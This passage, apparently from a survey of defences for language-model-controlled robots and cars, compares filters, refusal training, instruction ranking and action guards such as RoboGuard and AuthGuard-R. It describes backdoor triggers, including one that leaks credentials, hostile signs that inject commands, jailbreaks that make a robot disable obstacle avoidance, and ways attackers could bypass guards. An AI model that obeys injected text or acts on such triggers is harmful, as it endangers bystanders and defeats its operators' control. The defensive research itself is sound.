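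ONION is also a poor match for the other classes, because it filters out odd words, while RoboPAIR's jailbreaks and the text on most hostile signs are ordinary sentences. It might remove some of the extra words that POEX adds to a request, because they do not belong to the sentence, but Jiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. It also does not help against a trigger that is a normal part of the input. In *SilentCall* (2026), a software agent sends out the user's credentials only when the date in its system prompt falls in 2026, while its reply to the user stays the same. *SilentCall* notes that nobody can remove such a trigger from the input without knowing what it is.

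The second defence targets BALD's database attack, in which a retrieved entry contains the trigger word. The researchers put one such entry in the planner's input and added harmless worked examples beside it. Two examples were enough for the poisoned PaLM2 to follow the correct reasoning most of the time. With GPT-3.5, the attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time, even with ten harmless examples.

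The result for PaLM2 is encouraging for anyone who runs that model, but defenders cannot know beforehand whether their own model will behave the same way. The nuScenes database held 3 poisoned entries and 25 clean ones, and the system fetched only the closest match. Fetching several matches would dilute one poisoned entry, but an attacker with write access could add more.

### Refusal training and written rules

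In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model before deployment on harmful requests paired with refusals. This changes the model's weights but adds no checks while the machine runs. A robot's training must include refusals that cover commands as well as replies, and examples of the same request in both safe and dangerous surroundings, which chatbot training largely lacks.

If refusal training data includes many harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, the refusals might weaken, much as boundary scenes weakened BALD's scene trigger. This is an analogy, not a finding about refusal training, but it suggests that developers should measure how often a model fails to refuse harmful requests as well as how often it refuses harmless ones.

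Huang and colleagues describe SafeAgentBench, a benchmark with ten categories of harm, such as fire and electric shock, and a control group of safe tasks. Another benchmark, ASIMOV, tests whether a robot keeps to broad human values, which its designers write down as "robot constitutions".

The best recent evidence comes from tests of complete models, so it does not isolate the effect of refusal training. In the *RoboJailBench* tests, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview refused most requests that were plainly harmful, but rewording them usually got past its refusals. Refusal training also does little against backdoors, which have survived it in text models, or against prompt injection, because many injected orders are harmless in themselves.

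Rules written in the system prompt are easier to change than the model's weights. Two defence packages in the survey by Huang and colleagues, SafeEmbodAI and *Enhancing Reliability*, instruct the model to put safety instructions above the user's orders and to answer in a fixed format that other software can check. *Enhancing Reliability* reports a 30.8% increase in task success under injection attacks, and up to 325% in complex scenarios. SafeEmbodAI reports a 267% gain on a measure of how well the robot explores during a mission.

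These gains are hard to interpret. If 30.8% is a relative increase, it could be a rise from 50% to 65% or from 10% to 13%. Each package also combines rules with other measures, such as a record of past commands and their outcomes, so the rules may account for only part of the gain. Most importantly, task success does not measure attack success. In the August 2026 study by Nagaraja and colleagues, the robot teams completed both their own task and the attacker's in 13 of 30 runs with an injection. A score based on the task alone would count all 13 as successes.

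Huang and colleagues doubt that hardening the prompt can stop jailbreaks that use role play, because these exploit ambiguous wording. A fixed answer format stops only malformed commands, and the poisoned adapter that Xie and Wei-Kocsis built wrote its harmful commands in valid JSON.

### Filters that see the surroundings

A filter is a separate check that accepts or blocks a request before the planner acts on it. If it reads only the words, it has a minimum error rate that no amount of training can remove. Let $q(u)$ be the share of situations in which carrying out the request $u$ would cause harm. The filter has to give the same answer every time it sees $u$, so its average error rate is at least

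$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[\min\big(q(u),\,1-q(u)\big)\right]$$

If an order to walk forward is dangerous in 5% of situations, the filter can allow it and miss all the dangerous cases, or block it and stop the robot in the 95% of cases where walking is safe. Randomising the answer would do no better on average.

In principle, giving the filter the observation as well as the request removes this limit. But the filter then has to predict what the movement will do, and Blindfold's harmless-looking steps exploit weakness at that prediction. Adding the camera picture to catch more jailbreaks also exposes the filter to prompt injection, because a hostile sign in the scene can mislead it just as it misleads the planner.

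Several designs use a second or third language model for this job. Huang and colleagues describe SAFER, in which one model plans, another adds safety checks without seeing the planner's context, and a third scores the plan. They warn that models from the same family may share weaknesses. The probability that both the planner and the judge fail is

$$P(\text{both}) = P(\text{planner fails})\cdot P(\text{judge fails}\mid\text{planner fails})$$

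If each model fails 20% of the time, both fail 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when they always fail together. Using a judge from a different supplier should bring the rate closer to 4%, though SAFER's published design does not show how much closer.

A filter on requests usually can't detect a backdoor attack, because the user's request is innocent. A model that judges the finished plan could detect one, but because it checks the robot's actions, it is not a defence against only one class of attack.

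### Ranking instructions and keeping robots' inputs apart

The most direct defence against injected text is a fixed order of authority in which the operator's rules come first, the user's request comes second, and text from the surroundings has the least authority or none. A system prompt can state the order, or developers can train a model to follow it. Nagaraja and colleagues did not design their two-robot experiment to test this defence, but one result is relevant. In three of five runs, the planning module shared by both robots turned the notice seen by the first robot into harmful subtasks for the second. The second robot ignored them every time and followed its original task instruction.

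GPT-4o-mini does not rank its instructions reliably. It put the task above contradictory subtasks, but the first robot, which had the same task instruction, still obeyed a warning in its observations that seemed to come from the room.

The study tested a defence that gives each robot a separate model call. The table compares the two designs when only the first robot sees the hostile notice, over five runs each.

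| Measure | One shared call | One call per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the second robot took a harmful action | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmful actions per run, first robot | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Harmful actions per run, second robot | 3.4 | 0 |
| Share of the attacker's goals completed | 90% | 50% |
| Share of the food put away | 80% | 60% |
| Runs in which the team finished its task | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

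When the robots shared a model call, the model passed most of the harmful work to the second robot and kept the first on its task. When each robot had its own call, the first did all the harmful work itself and sometimes never returned to its task. Separate calls limit the damage from one notice but do not make any robot more resistant. When both robots saw the notice, the second took harmful actions in every run under either design.

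The researchers suggest three other measures that they did not test. Each robot could have its own memory, though the team would then lose the shared knowledge that lets it cooperate. Robots that handle untrusted input could come last in a shared prompt, because the harm spread only to robots listed later. This would help a team in which only one robot faces the public, but not a fleet in which every vehicle takes in untrusted input from the street. A monitor could also check each robot's written reasoning for threats that do not appear in its own observations.

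Software can also keep observed text away from the planner altogether. A perception program would convert each picture into a fixed set of values, such as object type, position and speed, and pass only those to the planner, so the words on a sign could not act as instructions. Huang and colleagues recommend related measures against injection, including filters that enforce a fixed input format. The drawback is that the system can read only what its designers listed. A driving system with "stop sign" and "road closed" on its list would still stop for a fake stop sign, but it would ignore a genuine notice that was unusual.

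None of these measures stops a jailbreak, because the user is entitled to give orders. They also fail against backdoors. Separate calls to a poisoned model all use the same poisoned weights, and a fixed list that includes bins still lets the planner learn that a bin is present, which can trigger the backdoor.

### Masking signs and checking what they change

Burbano and colleagues propose three defences against hostile signs and leave all of them to future work. The first is a filter that looks for text in the picture, for evidence of an injected instruction in the model's answer, or for both. Checking the answer alone is not enough. In one of their DriveLM examples, the model justified a dangerous left turn by the traffic signal and road markings and did not mention the hostile sign.

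The second defence is further training that teaches a model to resist text in the scene, or even discourages it from reading that text. The researchers tested only general-purpose models. They expect that training for driving would improve a model's driving but would not make it resistant unless the training included attacks. BALD's results were somewhat different, as fine-tuned driving planners were much harder to mislead with malicious examples in the prompt. Those planners read descriptions rather than pictures, so this result is compatible with the researchers' expectation.

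The third adapts provable defences against adversarial patches, which guarantee that no pattern below a certain size can change the model's answer. Such a defence could cover one region of the picture at a time and check whether the decision stays the same. This would flag a sign that alone turns "stop" into "drive on", but it would also flag a genuine stop sign, because covering either one changes the decision. The method can show that a decision depends on a piece of text, but not whether the text has authority.

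One way round this is to let text make the machine more cautious and never less. Write $c(a)$ for how cautious an action is. The system would accept the decision $a$ made with the text visible only if

$$c(a)\ \ge\ c(a_{\text{masked}})$$

where $a_{\text{masked}}$ is its decision with all text covered. A real stop sign would still work, and a poster telling the car to go would not. The rule would also block a road worker's sign that waves traffic past an obstacle, and it would do nothing against somebody who wants the car to stop. Ranking two turns by caution would be difficult as well. Burbano and colleagues did not test a rule of this kind, so its value rests on the reasoning alone.

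Verifying signs by other means, such as a map or a digital signature, has the weakness on open roads described earlier. This defence suits a warehouse or hospital better, because one organisation puts up all the notices there.

### Attackers who adapt

A test against a fixed set of attacks overstates a defence if the attacker can keep trying. If a filter lets through a share $p$ of an attacker's attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ gets through is

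$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A filter that stops 95% of attempts has a 64% chance of letting at least one through in 20 tries. Many attackers can also practise offline on a copy of the model, so the operator sees only the attempt that works.

Nagaraja and colleagues did this to their own defence, writing 12 versions of the hostile notice to get past the separate calls. The first seven targeted the shared planning module and took it over every time, but the second robot kept to its task. Four more targeted the shared memory. None of these made the robot do harm, though one left it idle for a step because it refused to handle the food. The twelfth was the message about protecting the food, described earlier, which did not contradict the task.

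In all five runs of that version, the attacker's story entered the shared memory, and in four of them it appeared in the second robot's reasoning. The only harmful action came 13 steps after the team had finished its task, so ending the session then would have prevented it. One successful attack in five runs is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 70%. The experiment therefore shows that the defence can fail, but not how often it does.

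Blindfold got most of its harmful instructions past the safeguard on GPT-4o's input in a single attempt. In Chepuri and Srivastava's tests, however, rewriting the injected messages in response to the model's answers barely helped the attacker against Claude Haiku 4.5.

Backdoor attackers can adapt too, by choosing a trigger or output that the expected defence does not look for. They can put the trigger in the scene if the defence removes words, or vary the output if it scans for fixed outputs. *MetaBackdoor* uses length as the trigger, so a word filter has no trigger word to delete.

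### The defences compared

In the table, "tested" means that researchers measured the defence against that class of attack. "Expected" means that the answer follows from how the defence works. "Untested" means that the defence might or might not work against that class, and the researchers named here did not measure it.

| Defence | Backdoor | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Expected: detect later changes, but not a dishonest supplier | Expected: no effect | Expected: no effect on signs; may help trace database entries |
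| Inspection of training data | Expected: finds wrong answers where a rule defines the right one; weak where honest data has errors | Expected: no effect | Expected: no effect |
| Scanning weights for a trigger | Tested on text models: found 36 of 41 with fixed outputs, flagged 0 of 13 clean. Untested on multimodal models | Expected: no effect | Expected: no effect |
| Removing ten unusual words | Tested: phrase trigger 100% to 24%, scene trigger 78% to 76% | Expected: little effect on ordinary sentences | Expected: little effect on ordinary wording |
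| Adding harmless examples | Tested on database triggers: two mostly restored PaLM2, ten did not restore GPT-3.5 | Untested | Untested |
| Refusal training | Tested on text models: backdoors survived | Tested as part of a whole model: 88.4% of plain requests refused, rewording succeeded 75% of the time | Expected: little effect on orders that are harmless in themselves |
| Written rules in the system prompt | Expected: little effect | Expected: weak against role play | Tested with false audio warnings: Qwen3-VL stopped in 10% of attacked trials, but all four models responded to under 7% of genuine hazards |
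| Filter on the request alone | Expected: no effect, as the request is innocent | Tested: Blindfold got 93.2% past it on GPT-4o | Expected: no effect on signs |
| Filter on the request and the surroundings | Expected: little effect unless it also sees the plan | Untested | Untested; the filter reads the hostile text too |
| Ranking instructions by source | Expected: no effect | Expected: protects the operator's rules at most | Tested only by accident: a second robot ignored injected subtasks in 5 of 5 runs, but the first obeyed the notice |
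| One model call per robot | Expected: no effect | Expected: no effect | Tested: spread to a second robot fell from 3 of 5 runs to 0 of 5; a tailored notice caused harm in 1 of 5 |
| Fixed fields instead of free text | Expected: stops written triggers, not objects | Expected: no effect | Expected: stops free wording, not a copied standard sign |
| Masking text in the picture | Expected: stops written triggers, not objects | Expected: no effect | Expected: stops hostile signs and genuine ones alike |
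| Verifying signs | Expected: no effect on objects | Expected: no effect | Expected: useful on closed sites, weak on open roads |

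## Checks on the robot's actions, whatever the cause

An action guard is a check between the model and the motors. It might stop a car from accelerating at a crossing whether the cause is a poisoned model, a passenger or a sign. If it does, an engineer who only wants to prevent a collision may not need to know the cause, though an investigator still would. After their attacks on three machines, Robey and colleagues called for such a guard, in the form of physical filters that put hard limits on a robot's actions and take its surroundings into account.

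Let $a$ be the action the model proposes and $\hat x$ the guard's estimate of the state of the robot and its surroundings. The check $C$ equals 1 if the action is allowed, and $a_{\text{safe}}$ is a fallback such as stopping:

$$a_{\text{run}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } C(\hat x,a)=1\\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The planner's weights $\theta$, the request $u$ and the retrieved entries $k$ do not appear in $C$. Poisoning or jailbreaking the planner therefore changes what it proposes but not what the guard allows. The observation $o$ still affects the guard, because $\hat x$ comes from the sensors. Many real guards depend on more than this formula shows, such as a language model or the user's words, and each addition gives an attacker another way to influence the guard.

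### How rules and a map become constraints

Software can't test a plan against "do no harm" until something works out what the rule forbids in a particular building. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, give that job to a language model and leave the checking to conventional software. Their guard is called RoboGuard, and the same five researchers had written the RoboPAIR attack. It works as follows:

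1. Before deployment, a designer writes safety rules in plain language and describes the functions the robot can call. The main tests used three rules, which were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to keep out of hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, its mapping software builds a graph of regions it can drive to and objects it has seen. Links show which regions connect and which region gives access to each object.
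3. A second language model, the "root of trust", reads the rules, the functions and the map, but never the user's request. It reasons through each rule in turn and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.
4. Software joins the constraints into one formula, $\phi_{\text{safe}}=\phi^{(1)}\wedge\dots\wedge\phi^{(n)}$, where $\wedge$ means "and".
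5. Software translates the planner's plan into a sequence of actions in the same notation and checks it against the formula.
6. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. If it fails, RoboGuard discards the plan and returns the safety constraints in its place.

In this notation $G$ means "always", $F$ "eventually", $\neg$ "not" and $\to$ "implies". If a hazard or a person makes region 1 off limits, the constraint is

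$$G(\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region}_1))$$

An emergency exit $e$ is harder, because the robot may drive past it but must not park there. The constraint for that is

$$G(\text{goto}(e)\to F(\neg\,\text{goto}(e)))$$

so every visit to the exit must be followed by a move elsewhere.

To check a plan, the software converts the formula into a finite state machine. The exit rule needs only two states: "clear", which is acceptable, and "at the exit", which is not. A plan that goes from the corridor to the exit and back ends in "clear" and passes, while a plan that ends at the exit fails. The check uses only the sequence of actions, so a story about a film script that persuaded the planner doesn't affect the result.

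Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output of this stage always satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever plan comes in. The proof covers only the constraints that the root-of-trust model wrote. RoboGuard failed in the tests when a constraint was missing or unsuitable, typically because the rule involved a complicated order of events or a subtle meaning. Some scenes required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

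RoboGuard also updates its constraints as the map changes. In one physical test, the robot was told to find a person and collide with them. Its map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let it explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them.

### How well the guard works

The main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both as the planner and as the root of trust. The researchers wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests and tried them in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each attack succeeded.

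| Attack | No guard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Hand-made template | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| RoboPAIR, run against the unguarded planner | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| RoboPAIR, told whether the guard blocked each attempt | not applicable | 2.5 |
| The same, with sight of the map | not applicable | 2.9 |
| The same, with sight of the constraints | not applicable | 3.8 |
| The same, with sight of both | not applicable | 5.2 |

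The planner completed all of its safe tasks with and without the guard. The paper's claim of a fall from 92.3% to under 2.5% is correct for a jailbreak prepared without the guard in place. The conclusion's figure of below 3% "even in adversarial settings" leaves out the stronger attackers in the last two rows. The rise from 2.5% to 5.2% is within the margin of error for 210 trials each, so it is unclear how much inside knowledge helps the attacker.

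On a real Clearpath Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none of the 35 with it. Zero successes in 35 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8%.

In these tests, Ravichandran and colleagues tried only jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, not a poisoned planner or a sign with malicious instructions.

The result also depends heavily on the guard's root-of-trust language model. In the office-building scenes, RoboPAIR's success rate was 4.3%. It rose to 12.8% when the researchers stopped this model from reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when they also made its output more random.

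An independent test produced much weaker results. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, published in October 2026, tested several guards with the same GPT-4o planner in a household simulator. It applied five jailbreak methods, including RoboPAIR, to 300 harmful instructions covering risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. The table shows percentages averaged over the five methods. EMBGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision are models trained to recognise unsafe content, and the versions in the table judged the finished plan.

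| Guard | Guard never intervened | Harm occurred in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 47.7 |
| RoboGuard | 82.1 | 23.9 |
| EMBGuard, text only | 38.0 | 19.6 |
| EMBGuard, text and picture | 66.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | 44.4 | 21.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text and picture | 66.1 | 34.1 |

Harm was half as common with RoboGuard as without a guard, whereas in its developers' tests RoboGuard stopped more than 97% of the RoboPAIR attacks that would have worked. The kind of harm is a likely reason for the difference. Most of the harmful behaviours in the developers' tests required the Jackal to go somewhere it should not, which constraints on regions describe well. Whether a robot starts a household fire depends on what it does with the objects it handles.

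Even the halving is hard to attribute to the guard. RoboGuard intervened in about 18% of episodes, so stopping harm in all of them would have lowered the rate by about 18 points, but it fell by almost 24. Something else must have contributed, such as chance variation between the runs or a change in how the planner behaved with the guard attached.

In both cases shown, the guard performed worse with the camera picture and the text than with the text alone. The benchmark's explanation is that simply adding the picture can dilute the safety signal in the text. These pictures contained no hostile signs, so an attacker who could put text in the scene might get past the guard even more often.

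### Positions the robot could reach

Constraints on regions do not account for speed or braking distance, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety. Reachability analysis covers such cases by calculating every state the robot could be in after each step of a plan, allowing for errors in its movement, and checking these states against the obstacles.

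Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, use this method on a robot whose language model issues low-level movement commands. If $\hat{\mathcal R}_j$ is the set of states the robot could reach at step $j$ and $\mathcal X_{\text{obs}}$ the set occupied by obstacles, the plan is safe when

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_j\cap\mathcal X_{\text{obs}}=\emptyset\quad\text{for every step } j$$

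The symbol $\emptyset$ means the two sets have nothing in common. If they overlap, the software adjusts the plan until they don't. If the software cannot finish within one time step, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

The software estimates the sets from recordings of the robot's past movements, so nobody has to write exact equations for the machine. It deliberately overestimates the size of each set, so an error is more likely to block a safe plan than to allow a collision.

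The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot senses all of them at once, and that it can brake to a halt within a known number of steps. The first assumption fails if a pedestrian is walking nearby, and the second fails if a parked van hides a child. Hafez and colleagues point to other methods that handle moving obstacles and limited sensing. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe SanDRA, which applies reachability to driving and permits only actions whose reachable sets stay within safe bounds.

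The methods differ in which harmful actions they can block. In the BALD attack, a poisoned driving planner accelerates towards a bin in the road. A reachability check should block the acceleration, whatever the planner's reason for it, as long as the sensors detect the bin. A constraint that lists forbidden regions might fail to block it, because the car is allowed to be on that road. But a reachability check would let a robot secretly photograph somebody, which RoboGuard's privacy rule is meant to prevent.

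Some guards check each action just before the robot carries it out, rather than checking the whole plan. *RoboSafe* (2025) generates a short piece of executable safety logic for every proposed action, based on what the robot has observed and done so far and not on the user's prompt. Under a role-play jailbreak, the guarded robot still carried out unsafe actions in 5.22% of cases on average. According to the October benchmark, a guard that checks at this stage may intervene after the robot has already carried out part of a harmful sequence.

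### Missions that are safe but unauthorised

All of these guards check whether an action is dangerous. In the earlier hospital example, a robot carrying medicine follows a printed notice to the wrong nurse station, and none of its movements is dangerous. Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. Their AuthGuard-R, published in September 2026, also checks whether the operator authorised the action.

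Before the robot starts, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The planner can then propose whatever it likes, but each action has to pass two gates:

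- The authorisation gate checks the signature, the expiry time and the robot's identity, and then whether the action is within the signed mission. Each value in the action carries a label for its source, such as the operator, the camera or the planner. Camera text can describe the surroundings but cannot change the destination.
- The safety gate checks separately whether the action is physically acceptable.

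With $G_A$ and $G_S$ as the two decisions, the robot acts only when both are positive:

$$\text{Exec}(s,a,t)=G_A(s,a,t)\wedge G_S(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and $t$ is the time. At the hospital, the gate would reject the new station because the signed mission names the old one. If the notice is genuine, the operator can sign an updated mission.

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorised actions by hand, including a changed destination, a swapped object and a mission reused on a different robot. The safety gate alone let all 11 through. With both gates, the system blocked all 11 and still accepted all seven legitimate actions. Because the researchers designed the unauthorised actions to be physically safe, the result shows that the gap exists but does not measure how often attackers could exploit it.

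They then used the authorisation gate to check the actions of the two planners from the injection tests described earlier. Those planners followed the injected change in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions.

A perfect score is less surprising here than it would be for a language model. The gate compares fields by fixed rules, so it should reject every mismatch in those fields. The errors come from the information it is given. In an early run, the researchers forgot to say in the mission that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low. The gate therefore allowed a return to base caused by an injected message. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

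A robot that mistakes one room for another could defeat the gate in a similar way. There is also little evidence on how often the gate blocks legitimate actions. It accepted all seven that were tested, but that result is consistent with a gate that wrongly blocks up to 35% of them. Chepuri and Srivastava call the evaluation preliminary, and it used neither a robot nor a simulator.

### The one test on a poisoned planner

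None of the guards described so far has been tested on a planner with a backdoor. Both RoboGuard and AuthGuard-R should work against one in principle, because RoboGuard's proof holds for any plan and AuthGuard-R's threat model gives the attacker full control of the planner.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested such a check on the small wheeled car whose poisoned adapter made it turn left against the user's instructions. They placed a second language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, between the planner and the controls to compare each proposed command with the user's instruction and block any that did not match. The attack's success rate fell from 83% to about 20%, and the car followed ordinary instructions about as well as before.

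The check raised the delay between instruction and movement from under one second to eight or nine. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 110 metres in eight seconds. Smaller checking models, with about 3 billion parameters, gave inconsistent judgements, so using one to speed up the check would probably make it less reliable.

The backdoor was also easy to detect, because a left turn plainly contradicts an order to go forward. BALD's planner, by contrast, accelerates towards an obstacle. If a passenger has asked for a turn at the next junction, a check that only compares the command with the request can't flag the acceleration, because the passenger didn't mention speed.

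This check would do little to stop a jailbreak, because if a user gets the planner to drive the car at someone, the planner's command matches the user's request.

### Who can reach the guard

A guard stops an attack only if the attacker cannot change the guard. The Unitree Go2 had an obstacle-avoidance system, but its language model could call a function that switched the system off. Robey and colleagues asked the model to call that function and to walk the robot forward, after which the robot would collide with any obstacle in its path.

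The remedy is to deny the planner access to the guard's settings and to place the guard on the only path to the motors. Chepuri and Srivastava add that the controller must not fall back on the planner's raw commands if the guard crashes. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the guard by making it fail.

A guard that uses a language model can also have a backdoor. RoboGuard's root-of-trust model never receives the user's request, so a trigger phrase spoken to the robot can't reach it. But it does receive the map, and an ordinary object on the map could be a trigger. In the system that Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested, the checking model receives the same instruction as the planner, so if one supplier had poisoned both models, a single phrase could trigger both backdoors.

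A guard that bases its checks on the scene can be misled by what the scene contains. RoboGuard's planner can ask a vision-language model about an object and add the answer to the map. If that answer repeated the words of a sign, the words would reach the root of trust, and a sign calling a hazardous area safe might then remove a constraint, though nobody has tested this. Ravichandran and colleagues say that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures and that the perception software needs its own safeguards.

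The table shows how each attacker could get past each guard. Only the Go2 jailbreak and RoboGuard's 5.2% come from tests. The other entries are inferred from the guards' designs.

| Guard | Supplier of a poisoned model | User with a jailbreak | Outsider with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2's obstacle avoidance | Can train the planner to switch it off | Can switch it off through the planner | Can do the same if the planner obeys the sign |
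| RoboGuard | Must poison the guard's model or the mapping software | Cannot address the guard's model; up to 5.2% of attacks succeeded | May reach the guard's model if scene text enters the map |
| Reachability check | Must tamper with the perception software or the recorded movements | Cannot reach it | Cannot reach it with words, but a hidden obstacle defeats it |
| Second model comparing command and request | Must poison the second model too, or choose a harm the request does not rule out | Passes if the command matches the harmful request | Cannot address it, as it does not read the scene |
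| AuthGuard-R | Must corrupt the software that writes missions or interprets actions | Can sign a harmful mission if authorised, which leaves only the safety gate | Cannot change a signed mission |

Some harmful actions get past a guard even when nobody has tampered with it. The Blindfold attack described earlier worked on a real robot arm with its safe mode on. Limits on speed and joint angles protect people from fast or violent movements, but not from a slow one that pours a toxic liquid into a cup.

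Attackers can also exploit the guard's fallback. Most guards stop the robot when they find no safe action, and stopping the robot was the only aim of the false-warning attacks described earlier. Someone who puts a fake hazard where the robot will map it could make a correctly working guard keep the robot still. In a warehouse this only delays work, but a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard, so the right fallback depends on where the machine is.
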